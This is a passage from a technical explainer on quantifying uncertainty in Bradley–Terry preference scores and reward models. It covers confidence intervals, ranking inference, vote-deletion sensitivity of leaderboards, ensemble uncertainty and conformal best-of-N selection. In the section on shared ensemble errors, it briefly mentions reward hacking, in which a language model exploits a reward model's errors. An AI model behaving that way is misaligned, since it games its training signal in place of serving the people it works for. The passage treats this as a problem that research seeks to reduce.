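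$$I=\begin{pmatrix}44.4&-24.8\\-24.8&46.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad I^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.0321&0.0172\\0.0172&0.0309\end{pmatrix}$$

The inverse contains the variances and the covariance of the estimated scores. This is because the surplus of actual over expected wins is roughly I times the error in the scores. The variance of that surplus is also I, since the outcome of one comparison has variance p(1−p). Solving for the error gives a variance of I⁻¹ I I⁻¹, which is I⁻¹. The variance of the gap is then

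$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r_A-\hat r_B)=0.0321+0.0309-2\times0.0172=0.0286$$

so its standard error is 0.17. With an estimated gap of 0.2, the 95% interval runs from −0.13 to 0.53, and 300 comparisons don't settle which apology is better. The comparisons with C do help a little, since the 100 direct votes alone would give a standard error of 0.20.

Error bars on single scores can't replace this calculation, because they depend on which constant one fixes:

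| What is fixed at 0 | Standard error of A | Standard error of B | Error of the gap if A and B were independent | Actual error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C's score | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| The average score | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

For a linear reward model, the same reasoning gives a variance of zᵀI⁻¹z, where z is the difference between the two responses' features and I is now the sum of p(1−p)zzᵀ over the training pairs. In the earlier example, only one training pair differed in whether it offered a discount code. One comparison provides at most 0.25 units of information, so the weight of that feature has a standard error of at least 2, and any lead C has because of its discount code is unreliable.

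All of this assumes independent judgements (correlated ones reduce the effective sample size) and enough data for a normal approximation. Han and colleagues prove that this approximation holds on large comparison graphs under a balancing condition, which requires the part of the gap's error that comes directly from chance in the votes to clearly outweigh a remainder that is larger on poorly connected graphs. The approximation can fail on a severely unbalanced graph, even a highly connected one. Their result covers a pair chosen in advance, but the shop picks A because it scored highest, which makes an overestimate more likely.

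### Many rivals at once

Suppose all eight apologies were equally good and people compared every pair equally often. The 95% interval for the score gap between two apologies chosen in advance would wrongly exclude zero 5% of the time, but the interval for the gap between the highest and lowest scorers would do so 51% of the time. The shop therefore needs simultaneous intervals, which have a 95% probability of all containing the true gaps. In this balanced case, each interval has to extend 3.03 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96.

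Gao, Shen and Zhang (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model*, worked out the errors for sparse random graphs. With many responses, the error of each maximum likelihood score is approximately

$$\hat r_i-r_i\;\approx\;\frac{\text{actual wins of }i-\text{expected wins of }i}{\text{information in the comparisons of }i}$$

This result holds even if people judge each compared pair only once, as long as the average number of opponents per response grows faster than (log N)^1.5. It can be used to build an interval for the rank of one response, widened generously to allow for errors in estimating all the others.

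Fan, Lou and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparisons*, replace that margin with a simulation, and they also construct a set that contains the whole top k with 95% probability:

1. Fit the scores and compute the standard error of every gap.
2. Split the estimated errors into the contributions of the separate rounds of judgements.
3. Multiply each round's contribution by a random number from a standard normal distribution, add the results up, and record the largest error of any gap in standard errors.
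4. Repeat this several hundred times and take the value that 95% of the results stay below. This value takes the place of 1.96.
5. Discard every response that at least k others lead by more than this many standard errors. The remaining responses form the set.

With 20 votes on each of the 28 pairs of apologies, 560 in total, a lead near the top has to be about 0.85 to rule out the lower-scoring apology. If the estimates equaled the true scores, the set for the best apology would be A and B, because A leads C by 1.0. The set for the best two would be A, B and C, because B leads C by only 0.8. Finding the single best apology with 95% certainty took about 3,200 comparisons, far more than the 560 needed for these sets.

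In a simulation with 60 items whose neighbouring scores were 0.033 apart, judges picked the best of three items at a time. With about 137,000 judgements, the set meant to contain the top five had 8.8 items on average, and with three times as many judgements it had 7.0. The set contained the true top five in all 500 runs, more often than the guaranteed 95%, so it was larger than necessary. The intervals for the rank of a single item were about half as long as those of Gao and colleagues.

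This method needs many judgements on each compared set and fails if each set has only one. *Spectral Ranking Inferences based on General Multiway Comparisons* (Fan, Lou and colleagues, 2023) removes that restriction and allows any fixed, uneven graph that has enough information about each item. It uses the spectral method and shows that running it a second time, with weights estimated from the first run, makes it as precise as maximum likelihood. But free scores still can't be compared across disconnected parts of the graph, so these intervals are of little use for ordinary preference data.

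### Removing a few votes

Another check is to find the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the winner. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied it to public leaderboards of language models in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*.

Testing the deletion of every small subset of votes is impractical, so one can first approximate how much deleting each vote would change the gap between a model inside the top k and one outside it. One then deletes the votes that most favour the higher-ranked model and refits the scores exactly. If the order changes, this shows conclusively that the selection depends on those votes, but the approximation may miss other small subsets whose deletion would also change the order.

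Deleting two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes (0.003%) changed the top model from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a model ranked below 40th. These votes had a large effect because a loss lowers a model's score in proportion to how unexpected it was, so a loss to a far weaker opponent counts almost twice as much as a loss to an equal.

The MT-Bench ranking was much steadier, taking 92 of 3,355 human votes (2.74%) to replace GPT-4 with Claude-v1 at the top. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert judges and carefully written questions explain this. But they also find that sensitivity depends on how close the scores are, and the top two models on Chatbot Arena were versions of the same model. MT-Bench ranked only six models, so a wider gap at the top may explain much of the difference.

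Finding the fewest votes whose deletion would reverse a result shows how heavily the result depends on a few votes, and a developer can then read those votes and judge whether they make sense. This test doesn't measure sampling error. If A beats B by 502,000 votes to 498,000, deleting just over 4,000 of A's votes (0.4% of the total) reverses the result, but two equally good responses would give A a lead that large only about once in 30,000 times. If A wins by 7 votes to 3, reversing the result requires deleting five of A's votes, half the total, but two equally good responses would give A at least 7 of 10 votes 17% of the time.

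These figures are for whole models with many votes each, not single responses to a prompt. One could test a reward model's pick the same way, by deleting influential training pairs and retraining, which takes little compute for a linear model on fixed features. In the discount-code example, deleting one pair would change the pick.

### Does the Bradley–Terry model fit at all?

Intervals for Bradley–Terry scores mean little if no set of scores explains the judgements. Under the model, the log-odds around any closed loop of comparisons add up to zero, so one can test for loops where they don't. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time, the log-odds add up to 2.08. With 25 votes on each pair, the standard error of that sum is about 0.73, and a test at the 5% level detects the cycle about 80% of the time.

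Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, combine the evidence from all pairs. When people judge every pair among N responses L times, the smallest misfit that any test can reliably detect is of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{NL}}$$

This formula depends on N because it pools data across pairs. We can learn almost nothing about the misfit on one pair from a few votes, but we can detect a small misfit spread over thousands of pairs. The guarantee for incomplete data requires a connected graph without bottlenecks.

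If the graph of compared responses has no loops, the data can't show whether the Bradley–Terry model fits, because scores chosen freely for each response can reproduce any win probabilities. Stars and chains have no loops, and neither does HelpSteer3-Preference, which has one compared pair per prompt. A reward model with shared features is easier to test because it makes the same prediction for any two pairs whose features differ in the same way. But a failed prediction could be due to inadequate features rather than the Bradley–Terry model.

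Passing the test isn't complete reassurance either. Makur and Singh show that a misfit of order 1/√N can already make a Bradley–Terry ranking differ from a ranking by average win rate. With a fixed number of judgements per pair, that is the same order as the smallest misfit a test can detect. (Maximum likelihood avoids this particular problem if people compare all pairs equally often.)

### Uncertainty estimates for neural reward models

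Nobody can invert the full information matrix of a model with billions of parameters, so developers use approximations. The usual one is an ensemble of reward models trained from different random starting points. The ensemble's score for a response is the average of its members' scores, and its uncertainty is their standard deviation. To save computing, the members can share one language model and differ only in small added parts. Another method, called dropout, trains a single model and randomly switches off some of its units each time it scores a response.

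The spread of an ensemble's scores can exaggerate its uncertainty about which response is better. If one member scores A and B at 2.0 and 1.8, and another scores them at 7.0 and 6.8, the standard deviation of each response's score is 3.5, even though the gap is 0.2 for both members. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods, therefore adds a training penalty that keeps scores centred around zero. For a selection that has already been made, one can instead compute the standard deviation of the gap.

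The last-layer method treats the model's internal features as fixed and calculates the uncertainty of the final weights from the information matrix, as one would for a linear reward model. It requires only one trained model, but it doesn't account for any error in the features.

*RewardUQ* tested dropout, the last-layer method and two kinds of ensemble on RewardBench. The last-layer method did best in most settings, but it did worse than an ensemble of small networks when the training data was UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method, and methods that keep the language model fixed did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. The bounds on win probabilities were almost never too narrow on average, but the measure used to check this doesn't penalise bounds that are too wide.

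Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, derive last-layer intervals that also account for differences in annotators' reliability. In simulations with three features, their 95% intervals for the weights contained the true values 94.8% to 95.8% of the time. Their theory keeps the number of features fixed as the data grows, so these simulations provide little evidence about a model with 4,096 features.

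They also propose a test of whether the data shows which of two responses is better. Its main version adds the variances of the two scores because, they reason, the responses come from different language models and are therefore independent. But the uncertainty comes from the estimated weights, which both scores share. Suppose the weights for an explanation and for compensation each have an independent standard error of 0.1. If both responses explain what went wrong and only one offers compensation, the gap between their scores has a standard error of 0.10, but adding the variances gives 0.17. When the two responses' features have opposite signs, adding the variances makes the interval too narrow instead. For dependent responses, they add the two standard errors, which is safe but often much too cautious.

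### Do these estimates improve best-of-N selection?

There is little direct evidence. *RewardUQ* didn't test selection, but Liu and colleagues tested a pessimistic rule, similar to that of Zhu and colleagues, that returns the response with the highest lower confidence bound. They report that it can improve on ordinary best-of-N in various settings, and their guarantee has the same 1/√m form.

Using a lower bound on each score has the same problem as single-score error bars. Suppose one candidate scores 1.0 with a standard error of 0.3, and another scores 0.7 with a standard error of 0.1. Their lower bounds are 0.41 and 0.50, so the rule picks the second. If both candidates also share a feature with the same value, whose contribution has an independent standard error of 1, the bounds become −1.05 and −1.27. The rule then picks the first, although the shared feature can't affect which response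 is better. It makes more sense to subtract a reference response's features first, or to work directly with the gaps between scores.

### Errors that all members share

An ensemble can only reveal errors on which its members disagree. Suppose each member's error in a gap has a shared part with a standard deviation of 0.4 and an individual part with a standard deviation of 0.2. Averaging five members reduces the individual part to 0.09, but the average's total error still has a standard deviation of 0.41. Because the members' scores differ by only about 0.2, the ensemble looks at least twice as accurate as it is, and adding members doesn't reduce the shared error.

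Members share errors because they usually have the same training pairs, labels and underlying language model. If the annotators overrate warm apologies, every member learns to overrate them, and the members agree most confidently on the wrong pick. In the discount-code example, where every member trains on the same misleading pair, training each one on a random resample of the pairs helps. About 37% of resamples omit a given pair, and the members trained on those will disagree with the rest. Resampling doesn't help with a bias present in all the labels. *RewardUQ* cites a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking, in which a language model exploits the reward model's errors.

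### Returning a set or abstaining

A developer can avoid relying on any model of the errors by calibrating the selection on new labels. The following rule is a simple form of conformal prediction:

1. Take 99 prompts that played no part in training, and have people find the best candidate for each.
2. For each prompt, note how far the reward model scores that candidate below its own first choice. The shortfall is zero if the two are the same.
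3. Sort the 99 shortfalls and take the 95th smallest as the margin.
4. For a new prompt, return every candidate whose score is within this margin of the highest.

If the new prompt comes from the same source as the other 99, its shortfall is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the order. The set therefore contains the best candidate at least 95% of the time, even if the reward model is poor, although a poor model produces large sets. If the margin were 0.5 and the apologies had their true scores, the shop would get A and B. The shop could use any set of one or two responses and have a person choose from any larger set. The guarantee holds even for errors that every model in an ensemble shares, but it doesn't cover biases that the people who labelled the 99 prompts share too.

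*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) provides some evidence on when to abstain. It compared ensembles, dropout and interval methods, including a conformal one, by their errors on the half of the examples where each was most confident. Most had lower error there than on a random half, but the gains were inconsistent across three datasets, and the paper's own method did best. The comparison did not measure how often a reward model picks the best of N candidates.

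The 95% guarantee is an average over all prompts, so it may not hold for those that remain after abstaining. If half of the prompts produce a set with a single response, and all of the failures (5% of all prompts) fall among them, a shop that trusts only those sets will be right 90% of the time.
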